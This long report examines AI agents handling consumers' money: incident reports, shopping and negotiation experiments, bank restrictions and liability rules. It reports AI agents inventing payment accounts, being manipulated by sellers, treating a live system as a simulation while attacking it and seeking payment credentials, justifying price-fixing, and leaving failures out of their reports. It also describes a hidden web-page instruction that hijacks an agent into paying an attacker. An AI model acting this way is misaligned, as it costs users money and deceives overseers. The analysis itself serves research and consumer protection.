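These cases do not show how often AI agents misspend consumers' money. Only one involved a consumer loss, of $31.43, and its entry in the AI Incident Database contains a single news report, while the entry for the Grok case contains two. Three of the four cases involved cryptocurrency, probably in part because blockchains make transfers public and because people in that industry were early to give agents wallets.

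Some entries in incident databases are too unreliable to count. One example is the OECD's *AI Agents Bypass Smartphone Security, Causing Financial Harm* (2025), from a monitor that collects news automatically and uses AI to summarize it. According to the summary, users lost money, but the explanation below it reads "no actual harm or incident has occurred".

Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes a more recent, unconfirmed consumer case in which an assistant called Instinct canceled a user's flight and ran up a $200 restaurant no-show fee. If the report is accurate, the fee is an example of a cost that a check on purchases could miss, because a reservation may be free when the agent makes it and lead to a charge only if the customer doesn't arrive.

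Banks may know of other cases. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who said that major US banks had found outside AI agents in customers' accounts, and that some agents seemed to attempt actions the customers had not requested. The customers had generally given the agents their logins. Mills identifies no customer who lost money, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Several banks have begun restricting outside agents.

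Mills's sources also said that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. An agent's mistaken payment may therefore look like the customer's own in the bank's records. Small errors are also unlikely to become public, since a person who gets a refund for an unwanted $12 order has little reason to tell a reporter. There have probably been many more mistaken payments than have been publicly reported.

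As of December 5, 2026, no regulator appears to have brought a public case over payments made by an AI agent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, but over an alleged attack by 700 of its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026)). Without a case like those against Digit or ACI, no regulator has published an agent company's internal records of failed payments. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of payments that agents made correctly, which researchers can count in controlled experiments.

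## Tests of AI agents with money to spend

In an experiment, researchers can count an agent's correct payments as well as its mistakes. They can also give several agents the same task, or move one product on a web page and see whether that changes what the agent buys. But most tests of agents that handle money have used invented shoppers or friendly volunteers, and many used models from 2025 that companies have since replaced.

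### Project Vend: a shop run by Claude

For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

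Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. Employees had started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold them at a loss. It gave discounts to people who pressed for them and gave some items away. It also offered 25 percent off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. To break even at that discount, a shop must set list prices a third above cost, or $80 for an item that costs it $60. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

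Claudius also invented facts. For a time, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. Underpricing cost the shop money, but this error could have sent a customer's payment to a stranger. On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had never happened. Claudius tracked the shop's balance in the same kind of notes, so an invented entry could have affected later spending decisions. A false record could be as expensive as the missing ownership record that led Lobstar Wilde to give away its tokens.

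#### The second phase

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up on *Project Vend* describes better results with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item and could collect a customer's payment before ordering. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

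Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the supervisor refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspected that the shop made money in spite of the supervisor, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A company that uses one AI agent to approve another's payments could have the same problem.

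Both agents were still easy to talk into bad deals. They were ready to lock in a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions months ahead, until an employee told them a 1958 US law bans such contracts. If the market price had risen to $1, the shop would have owed the buyer $140. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Project Vend cannot show which change helped most, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Claudius could not pay suppliers by itself. In the second phase, Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a person would approve every purchase. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how agents set prices and grant refunds than about what they would do with a credit card.

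### Magentic Marketplace: the advantage of answering first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. The larger version had agents for 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The Microsoft-led team invented all the customers and businesses, and no real money moved.

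The researchers scored each purchase with the formula U = V × F − P. V is the order's value to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items, and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. Suppose a customer wants a meal at a restaurant with live music, and the average price of the items is $20, so V is $40. An agent that meets every requirement for $18 scores $22, while one that pays $15 at a restaurant without live music scores −$15.

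When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total score. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with more search results. Going from three results to 100 in the restaurant market cut the total score by 4 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 figure may understate what the model can do, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning.

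The agents also strongly favored whichever business answered first, choosing the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely the third. The most even split came from GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. A business could therefore gain more by replying faster than by lowering its price.

Accepting the first offer costs a customer nothing if later offers are no better, so these percentages do not measure lost money. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that accepting first offers helps explain why more search results led to worse purchases. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first offer from one of them.

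The researchers also tested whether dishonest businesses could manipulate the agents, and counted how many of three payments the manipulator received. Manipulation had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave the manipulator fewer than one of the three payments on average, although Gemini averaged 1.6 in one restaurant test. GPT-4o and two small open models often gave the manipulator all three payments under the strongest attacks. A determined fraudster would probably succeed more often, because the simulated businesses did not learn from failed attempts.

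### How a store's page changes what an agent buys

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied how AI agents make the final choice of a product in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They built a mock store that displayed eight products, copied from Amazon, in two rows of four, and asked each agent to pick a good one for a typical person. For each of eight product types, such as toothpaste and office lamps, they created 500 versions of the page with random changes to position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. Because the changes were random, differences in what the agents bought show the effect of each feature.

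The researchers then estimated a score for each product by adding up the effects of its features. In their model, the chance that an agent picks a product with score U is e^U divided by the sum of e^U for all eight products. The table applies their estimates to eight identical products, where only position affects the choice. Without a position effect, every figure would be 12.5 percent.

| Position on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
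|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Bottom row, fourth column | 5% | 4% | 12% |

GPT-4.1 was almost nine times as likely to buy a product at the top left of a web page as the same product at the bottom right. Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much, and the effect remained when they received a plain text list instead.

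In *Magentic Marketplace*, by contrast, the order of search results made little difference to GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be because those agents had specific requirements and instructions to find the lowest price, while the mock store's agents had only a vague request. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to prioritize price made them more sensitive to it, though some position bias remained. Users who give precise instructions may therefore get better purchases.

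A badge reading "Overall Pick" raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude was about as likely to choose a product at $19.20 with the badge as the same product at $10 without it. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced the chance of selection, but the agents favored products the store endorsed, even though many stores earn a commission on each sale.

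The agents also made some plain errors, but these often cost little. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. GPT-4o failed more than 25 percent of the time when the discount was 1 percent. Missing a 1 percent discount on a $30 lamp costs 30 cents, and the agents made far fewer mistakes when the discount was 10 percent.

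Sellers could exploit the agents' preferences without lying. The researchers had another AI rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The new description made no significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of product type and shopping model, but in the other six it raised the product's share of purchases by 9 to 24 percentage points.

When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. This may be the most troubling result for people who give an agent standing authority, because a software update can suddenly change which products the agent buys even when its instructions stay the same.

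The mock store left out much of ordinary shopping, including product pages, returns and a user's past purchases. The researchers did not run the same test on people, who are also known to favor products near the top of a page. The results show that agents have biases, but not that they shop worse than their users would.

An agent that works for the store can also influence the customer directly. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Persuasive conversations led many more participants to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did, even though the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random. But when participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, the groups did not differ significantly, so the experiments don't clearly show that persuasion left people with books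 they valued less.

### Project Deal: a disadvantage that users did not notice

Anthropic ran a more realistic test in December 2025, with real people and their own belongings. It gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated on Slack for a week without asking them to approve anything. In the version of the market where the employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that participants were broadly satisfied and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

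Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost people roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

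The average participant made 5.4 deals in the real market. If those were split evenly between buying and selling, the weaker model, Haiku, would cost that person about $14. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fairest score. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

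Like Betterment's clients, these people could not easily tell when their software had missed a gain. Participants who told their agents to bargain hard did not pay significantly less, and they did not sell for significantly more once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

Some agents acted on too little information. One bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that asking him would have prevented. Another wrote as if it were a person moving into a new home. These mistakes were harmless among colleagues who had volunteered for an experiment, and nobody was trying to defraud the agents. Project Deal shows that agents can complete ordinary trades, but gives little evidence of how they would cope with dishonest strangers.

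### Mistaking real systems for simulations

By late 2026, some newer models had become much better at staying within their instructions. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test of whether agents exceed the scope of a task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test did not involve payments, but Operator's egg purchase was the same general kind of error.

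An agent can do harm if it mistakes real actions for simulated ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Along the way, it tried to use payment-processor credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognize that the system was real when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier history. Anthropic concluded that the model's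 reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue the task.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Therefore, a warning such as "this account may be live" might not stop an agent from sending money.

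Suppose a developer tells an agent it is using a test account and asks it to issue 50 refunds of $40 each. If someone has connected the agent to the live account by mistake, the company pays out $2,000. The bank's confirmations would be evidence that the money was real, but an agent could dismiss them as part of the simulation. As with ACI's speed test, the safeguard is a test system that cannot send real payments.

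An agent may still attack a system after recognizing that it is real. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. An agent paying bills could similarly pay a business called Riverside Plumbing that the user has never hired, because it has the same name as the one the user did hire.

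In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models took those actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. A model that behaves recklessly in a simulation might still be careful with real money, and a test with no real systems to harm cannot show whether it would be.

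Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The models were following instructions to carry out cyberattacks, without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, and each run took 10 to 34 hours. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent buying groceries would make errors. But a monitoring system that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A bank that reviewed a payment by reading the agent's explanation could be misled in the same way.

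Biased reasoning also appeared in a business test, where Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices with competitors after earlier describing the practice as unethical.

### Leaving failures out of the report

An agent can follow its instructions and still cause a loss if it does not report that it failed to finish a task. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

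A missed payment may cost the user money before anyone notices it, while a missing file is a minor problem if the user notices it soon. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay four bills by Friday, and the electric company's website rejects the card. If the agent pays the other three and reports that it has dealt with the bills, the user has no reason to check until the late fee arrives. A card alert can help a user catch an unwanted purchase, as it did with Fowler's eggs, but the bank sends no alert about a payment that nobody made.

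The same omission could hide a subscription the agent failed to cancel or a refund it failed to request before the deadline. A daily comparison with the bank's records, like the one ACI must now make, could catch many of these cases. A request such as "get the best deal on car insurance" would be harder to check, because the bank's records would not show that the agent had been unable to open two insurers' websites.

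OpenAI's tests show that a newer model can take fewer improper actions and still give a less complete account of its work. A company that tests only whether its agent makes unauthorized payments would miss the less complete reporting. The tests did not measure how often agents leave failed payments out of their reports, and a clear error from a payment service may be easier for an agent to report than a missing file.

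## Who pays when an AI agent gets it wrong

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks said they would not let outside AI agents move customers' money. In November, some banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for whatever an agent does in their accounts. The new terms change little when an agent makes an ordinary mistake, because customers already have only a weak claim against the bank under US law. They could matter much more when an attacker takes control of the agent.

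### The October restrictions

The restrictions followed Meta's launch of Muse, an AI personal assistant, in September. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes what three banks announced:

- Bank of America told CNBC on October 14 that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it had worked out who was liable for payments that AI authorized. It wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account.
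- JPMorgan Chase said on its third-quarter results call that it would block agents from client accounts, citing "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. It would not let outside agents operate in its systems until its own protective tools were ready.
- Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms.

Charles Schwab took the same position that week and was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

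It is less clear whether Wells Fargo was locking out AI agents in October. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) includes it among the banks that were, while Mills names it only as one of several banks trying to contain the risks. The terms Wells Fargo introduced in November allow it to block some AI tools but set conditions for using others, so it probably had no complete ban.

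Most banks still allow, or plan to allow, read-only access, which lets an agent see that a bill is due but not pay it. The restrictions apply only to the banks' own websites and apps, so they would not have prevented Operator's egg purchase, which used a card Fowler had saved with Instacart.

### The November terms

Citi changed its online user agreement in the week of November 16. The new version cautions customers against using outside agents with its website and app, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). A Korean news report, 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026), adds that Citi treats everything an agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. PNC and Citizens made similar changes.

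Wells Fargo's terms took effect on November 24. Customers accepted them just by continuing to use the bank's online services. In its summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank explained that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

The agreement is much stricter than the summary. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes a section under which the bank considers an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The bank does not monitor what agents do, even when an agent acts on manipulated information. A customer who read only the summary would not learn that they might have to pay for an attack on their agent. The definition of an agent is broad enough to include a simple scheduled bookkeeping script.

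#### Ending an agent's access

Wells Fargo makes customers responsible for "properly and timely revoking any authorization" and for keeping evidence that they did so. Customers remain responsible for what the agent does until they notify the bank.

Suppose a customer switches off an agent in its app on Monday morning, but a fault lets it send $400 that afternoon. The customer notices on Tuesday and calls the bank. Under the terms, the customer is responsible for the $400 because the bank did not know on Monday that the customer had withdrawn permission. Customers who want to end an agent's access should tell both the bank and the agent's developer, keep a record of the call, and change the password.

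Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) treats every transaction made by a delegate the customer has appointed, such as a relative or bookkeeper, as authorized by the customer, including those the customer "did not want or intend". This lasts until the customer tells the bank otherwise and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, an older, undated agreement, goes further by treating any access with a valid login as authorized, whoever is using it.

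Wells Fargo gives human delegates their own usernames and passwords, and the customer can limit some of them to viewing the account. An agent that logs in with the customer's password has the customer's full access, and the bank may not know it is there. If banks gave agents separate logins too, they could limit what each agent did and cut it off without locking out the customer.

### One mistaken $400 purchase

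Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy an office chair for no more than $150. The agent misreads the page and buys one for $400.

When an AI agent makes a mistaken purchase, the customer probably has a binding contract with the store. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted according to the law firm Proskauer, lets software form a contract even if no person reviews it. The act also lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's software, such as typing the wrong quantity on a website that offers no chance to correct it. That exception is unlikely to help the customer here, because the mistake came from the customer's own software and most stores show the order before payment.

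The store's return policy is therefore the customer's best chance of getting the money back. Even with a 15 percent restocking fee, the customer would lose $60 instead of $400. If the store refuses the return, the customer's rights against the bank depend on how the agent paid.

#### If the agent used a debit card or bank login

The main obstacle is Regulation E's exclusion for anyone the customer gave access to. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies it to AI agents, including those that go beyond what the customer intended. The $150 limit therefore doesn't affect the bank's liability unless the customer had already told the bank that the agent no longer had permission.

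The customer would probably lose an argument that the exclusion doesn't cover software because it covers only a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization. If a court treats the agent as acting for its developer, the exclusion applies because the developer is an organization to which the customer gave access. If the court treats the agent as only the customer's tool, then the customer made the payment, and a transfer is unauthorized only if someone else started it.

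#### If the agent used a credit card

Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment is unauthorized if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder then owes at most $50.

The $150 limit means the agent had no actual authority to spend $400. Implied authority, which covers the ordinary steps to complete a task, might extend to paying for delivery but not to buying a much more expensive chair. That leaves apparent authority, which exists when a third party reasonably believes an agent may act for someone. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a supplier that she can order new products for the bar. The belief must come from something the principal (here, the customer) has said or done.

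A customer who logs an agent in to a store account with a saved card gives the store good reason to accept the agent's orders. An older case, *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), also favors the card issuer. A company let a pilot use its credit card to buy fuel for certain flights, and the pilot bought about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held that the company had to pay because it had given the pilot apparent authority by handing over the card.

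The customer could reply that the store thought it was dealing with the customer, so it had no belief about an agent's authority. This argument is reasonable, but a court may reject it because the customer's own conduct made the agent's order look genuine. The customer would probably lose on authorization, though this is less certain than with a debit card.

Credit cards also give customers rights that do not depend on whether they authorized the charge. Customers can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the store did not deliver as agreed. For purchases over $50, they can sometimes refuse to pay the card issuer for the same reasons they could refuse to pay the store. These rights would help if the store had advertised the chair at $150 and charged $400, but not much if the agent misread an accurate page.

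| | Debit card or bank login | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| What decides whether the payment was authorized | Whether the customer gave the agent access and had not told the bank that it had ended | Whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| Effect of the $150 limit | None on the bank's liability | Rules out actual authority, but not apparent authority |
| Rights over faulty or undelivered goods | Much weaker under federal law | The customer can dispute the charge or sometimes withhold payment |
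| Likely result for the $400 chair | Customer pays | Customer probably pays |

In practice, a customer may do better than the table suggests, because the card networks have their own "zero liability" rules for unauthorized payments. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a bank that refunds a cardholder can often recover the money from the merchant. To keep the money, the merchant has to show that the cardholder properly authorized the payment, which is difficult when an agent placed the order. The merchant may therefore end up paying for a mistake it did not make. A dishonest customer could also order a chair, change their mind and blame an agent.

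### When an attacker controls the agent

Suppose an AI agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and sends $400 from a customer's checking account to an attacker. The customer receives nothing in return, so the main question under Regulation E is who started the transfer.

The bank can argue that the agent started the transfer, using access the customer had given it. If a human assistant with the customer's login paid a fake invoice, the exclusion would probably apply, because the customer had trusted the assistant with the account. The customer can argue that the attacker started the transfer by controlling the agent, and that the customer never gave the attacker access. The CFPB's guidance protects consumers who are tricked into sharing a login, but here the attacker tricked the software. The comparison with a human assistant seems to favor the bank, although an attacker who can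 dictate an agent's every step looks more like a thief using a stolen card.

The customer has a much stronger claim if an attacker steals the login from the agent's developer and uses it directly, because the thief starts the transfer without the customer ever having given them access. A bank customer whose login leaked from the developer's systems, as 3Commas users' keys did, would therefore have a better claim than one whose agent followed instructions on a malicious web page. Citi's reported terms hold the customer responsible after a hack without making this distinction.

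The same distinction matters for credit cards. Someone who steals a card number from an agent's developer has no authority to use it, so the cardholder owes at most $50. If the attacker instead gets the agent to buy a $400 gift card from an honest store, the store can still argue that the agent had apparent authority.

### What a bank's terms cannot change

The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) overstates customers' liability on personal accounts when it describes the new terms as making them "fully liable" for incorrect transfers by AI assistants. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away the rights it gives them, and the official commentary on Regulation E does not let a bank increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless. Wells Fargo acknowledges its terms are "subject to applicable law or regulation".

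The terms therefore cannot turn an unauthorized transfer into an authorized one. If a thief steals a login from an agent's developer, Regulation E should still protect the customer. The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. That could be difficult for banks that cannot tell a customer's agent from a thief's, because their records may show only a valid login. Wells Fargo's demand that customers keep evidence of revoking an agent's access shifts some of the practical burden to them, but federal law still requires the bank to prove authorization.

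Regulation E does not cover business accounts, so contract terms matter more there. A self-employed plumber whose agent pays a fake $400 invoice from a business account may have no claim unless the bank failed to follow its own security procedures or ignored a notice that the agent's access had ended.

Even an unenforceable term can save a bank money if customers believe it. A customer who reads that using an agent is "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may not report a transfer that the bank would have to refund. In June 2024 the CFPB warned that companies can deceive consumers by putting unlawful terms in their contracts, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents.

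### Fraud prevention or cheap deposits

The banks have good reasons to worry about agents that use customers' passwords. As with the leak at 3Commas, a single attack on a popular agent could expose many accounts at once. Mills reports that agents have also contacted banks' call centers, and that one executive had trouble telling whether an agent had the customer's permission. Bank of America says it is working with developers so that customers can trace money that an agent has moved.

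According to JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, a company should first confirm which agent it is dealing with and whom the agent represents, then confirm that the user has allowed this type and amount of payment. A shared password confirms neither, which gives a company reason to block agents that use one, but not to refuse payments from an agent that can pass both checks.

The banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Albu describes a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, warned that AI assistants could automatically move households' spare cash to accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent. The average US checking account pays 0.1 percent. A $5,000 balance would earn $5 a year at that rate and $200 at 4 percent.

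JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. According to the Apollo report, paying 3 percent on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. Customers can already move this money themselves, but many don't bother, and an agent could do it for them every day.

Lenders themselves have raised the risk to deposits with regulators, so it is very likely part of why they restrict agents. JPMorgan is building a tool called Smart Cash to move customers' spare cash automatically. If banks' only objection were that software moves money without approval each time, it would apply to their own products too. They can answer that they control the security of those products and know whom to hold responsible. Schwab has a similar conflict of interest, since it earned money from the cash its robo-adviser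 made clients hold.

The economist's argument is about lending and bank stability as well as bank profits. Banks use cheap deposits to make loans, so losing those deposits quickly could make loans more expensive or weaken some banks. That is a reason for regulators to consider how fast deposits can move, but it does not explain why a customer should pay for a fraudulent transfer.

#### Consumer groups

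Consumer groups were asking for broader protection before agents became common. The National Consumer Law Center supported the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill that would have extended Regulation E to payments that fraudsters trick consumers into making. Its argument applies well to hijacked agents. Banks can delay suspicious payments and spread the losses across millions of accounts, while a customer may be unable to see a hidden instruction on a web page. Banks also have less reason to stop these attacks if they never pay for the losses.

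The argument is weaker for ordinary mistakes. A bank that receives a valid order for $400 cannot know that the customer wanted a $150 chair. The agent's developer is better placed to prevent that error, because it can require the agent to ask before exceeding the customer's limit.

#### Agent developers

Some developers argue that an agent should have the same rights as its user. Perplexity, an AI search company, made this argument in its dispute with Amazon over a shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. PYMNTS reports that a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the agent in March 2026 because Amazon had not authorized its access and the users' permission was not enough. Banks could use similar reasoning against agents they have not approved, although the order was not a final judgment.

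Perplexity's argument also has a disadvantage for users. If the law treats an agent as the user when it logs in, it is harder for the user to claim afterward that the agent's purchase was someone else's.

Other developers are negotiating with banks. Bank of America is drafting liability rules with agent companies, and Beliūnas reports that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's assistant to connect. A formal agreement could settle which company repays the customer and which bears the loss. Without one, a customer whose bank refuses a refund has to pursue the developer.

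Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, people and companies sued over an AI system that they built, altered or used cannot defend themselves by saying that the system acted on its own. A customer who sues a developer still has to show that the developer was legally at fault. Because the law also covers users, a customer whom a store sued over a purchase the agent made could not blame the agent either.

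The developer's contract may limit what the customer can recover. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a customer who lost $400 could recover at most $100 if they used a free service, or $240 if they had paid $20 a month for a year.

### What US regulators have said

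US regulators have said little publicly about the banks' terms. Bank executives contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid growth in customers using agents for transactions, and the Fed declined to comment. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions, and that officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize an agent and who is liable when it fails.

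One can approve of the restrictions without approving of the liability terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining whether lenders were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for agents' actions. If regulators apply the legal test for unfairness, much will depend on whether customers could reasonably have avoided the loss. A bank can argue that customers were free not to use an agent, but that argument is stronger against a customer who ignored a clear warning than against one who read a summary that did not mention attacks.

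### How the UK and EU rules differ

The UK and EU rules on unauthorized bank payments are very similar because the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 implemented the EU's second Payment Services Directive before the UK left the EU. Under both, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it. Neither has a rule like the one in Regulation E, under which a payment made by anyone the customer gave access to is automatically excluded from counting as unauthorized.

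| | US, Regulation E | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| What can leave the customer with the whole loss from an agent's payment | Giving the agent access, until the customer tells the bank that it has ended | Consenting to the payment, acting fraudulently, or breaking security duties intentionally or through gross negligence |
| Usual time limit for reporting | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | 13 months after the payment |
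| Time limit for a refund | 10 business days, or longer with provisional credit | End of the next business day, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the customer |

This does not guarantee a refund for the chair. The customer's contract with the bank sets out how the customer gives consent, and the bank could argue that an order through the agent counted as consent. It could also argue that a customer who deliberately shared a password had intentionally broken the duty to keep it safe. The bank would need evidence for that claim, and a record of a valid login is not necessarily enough.

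Banks in the UK and EU must generally require two forms of identification for online payments, and the customer's approval must usually be tied to the amount and recipient. An agent making a $400 purchase would often have to wait while the customer approved that exact amount on a phone. A customer who approved it without looking would still have authorized the purchase. If the payment was unauthorized and the bank had not required this check, the customer would owe nothing unless they had acted fraudulently.

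These rules also make a general ban on agents harder to impose. Licensed companies can start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent, and a bank needs an objective reason, such as suspected fraud, to refuse them access. If an unauthorized payment goes through such a company, the bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault. An agent's developer could obtain a license or work with a company that has one. The UK has also required its nine largest banks to let approved services move money automatically between a customer's own accounts, the kind of transfer that threatens US banks' cheap deposits.

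The EU's new digital identity wallets may also make identification easier. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says I Agree, Who's Consenting* explains that they can carry a statement of what an agent may do, for how long and up to what amount.

Since October 2024, UK banks have also generally had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 when criminals trick them into sending a domestic bank transfer. But the rule covers deception of the consumer, so it is uncertain whether it would apply if a scam caused an AI agent to send the money while the consumer was asleep.

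## Spending limits, signed mandates and refund guarantees

A dispute over an agent's purchase often depends on what the user allowed the agent to do, and a valid login or saved card is poor evidence of that. Google and the card networks are developing permissions that state an agent's limits in a form other companies can check. These limits can cap a loss, but an agent can stay within them and still buy the wrong thing. American Express and a group of researchers have therefore proposed ways to cover the cost of such mistakes.

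### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins, now leads work on the specification. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits a user's permission into a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the store, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the payment companies. Each mandate carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the document.

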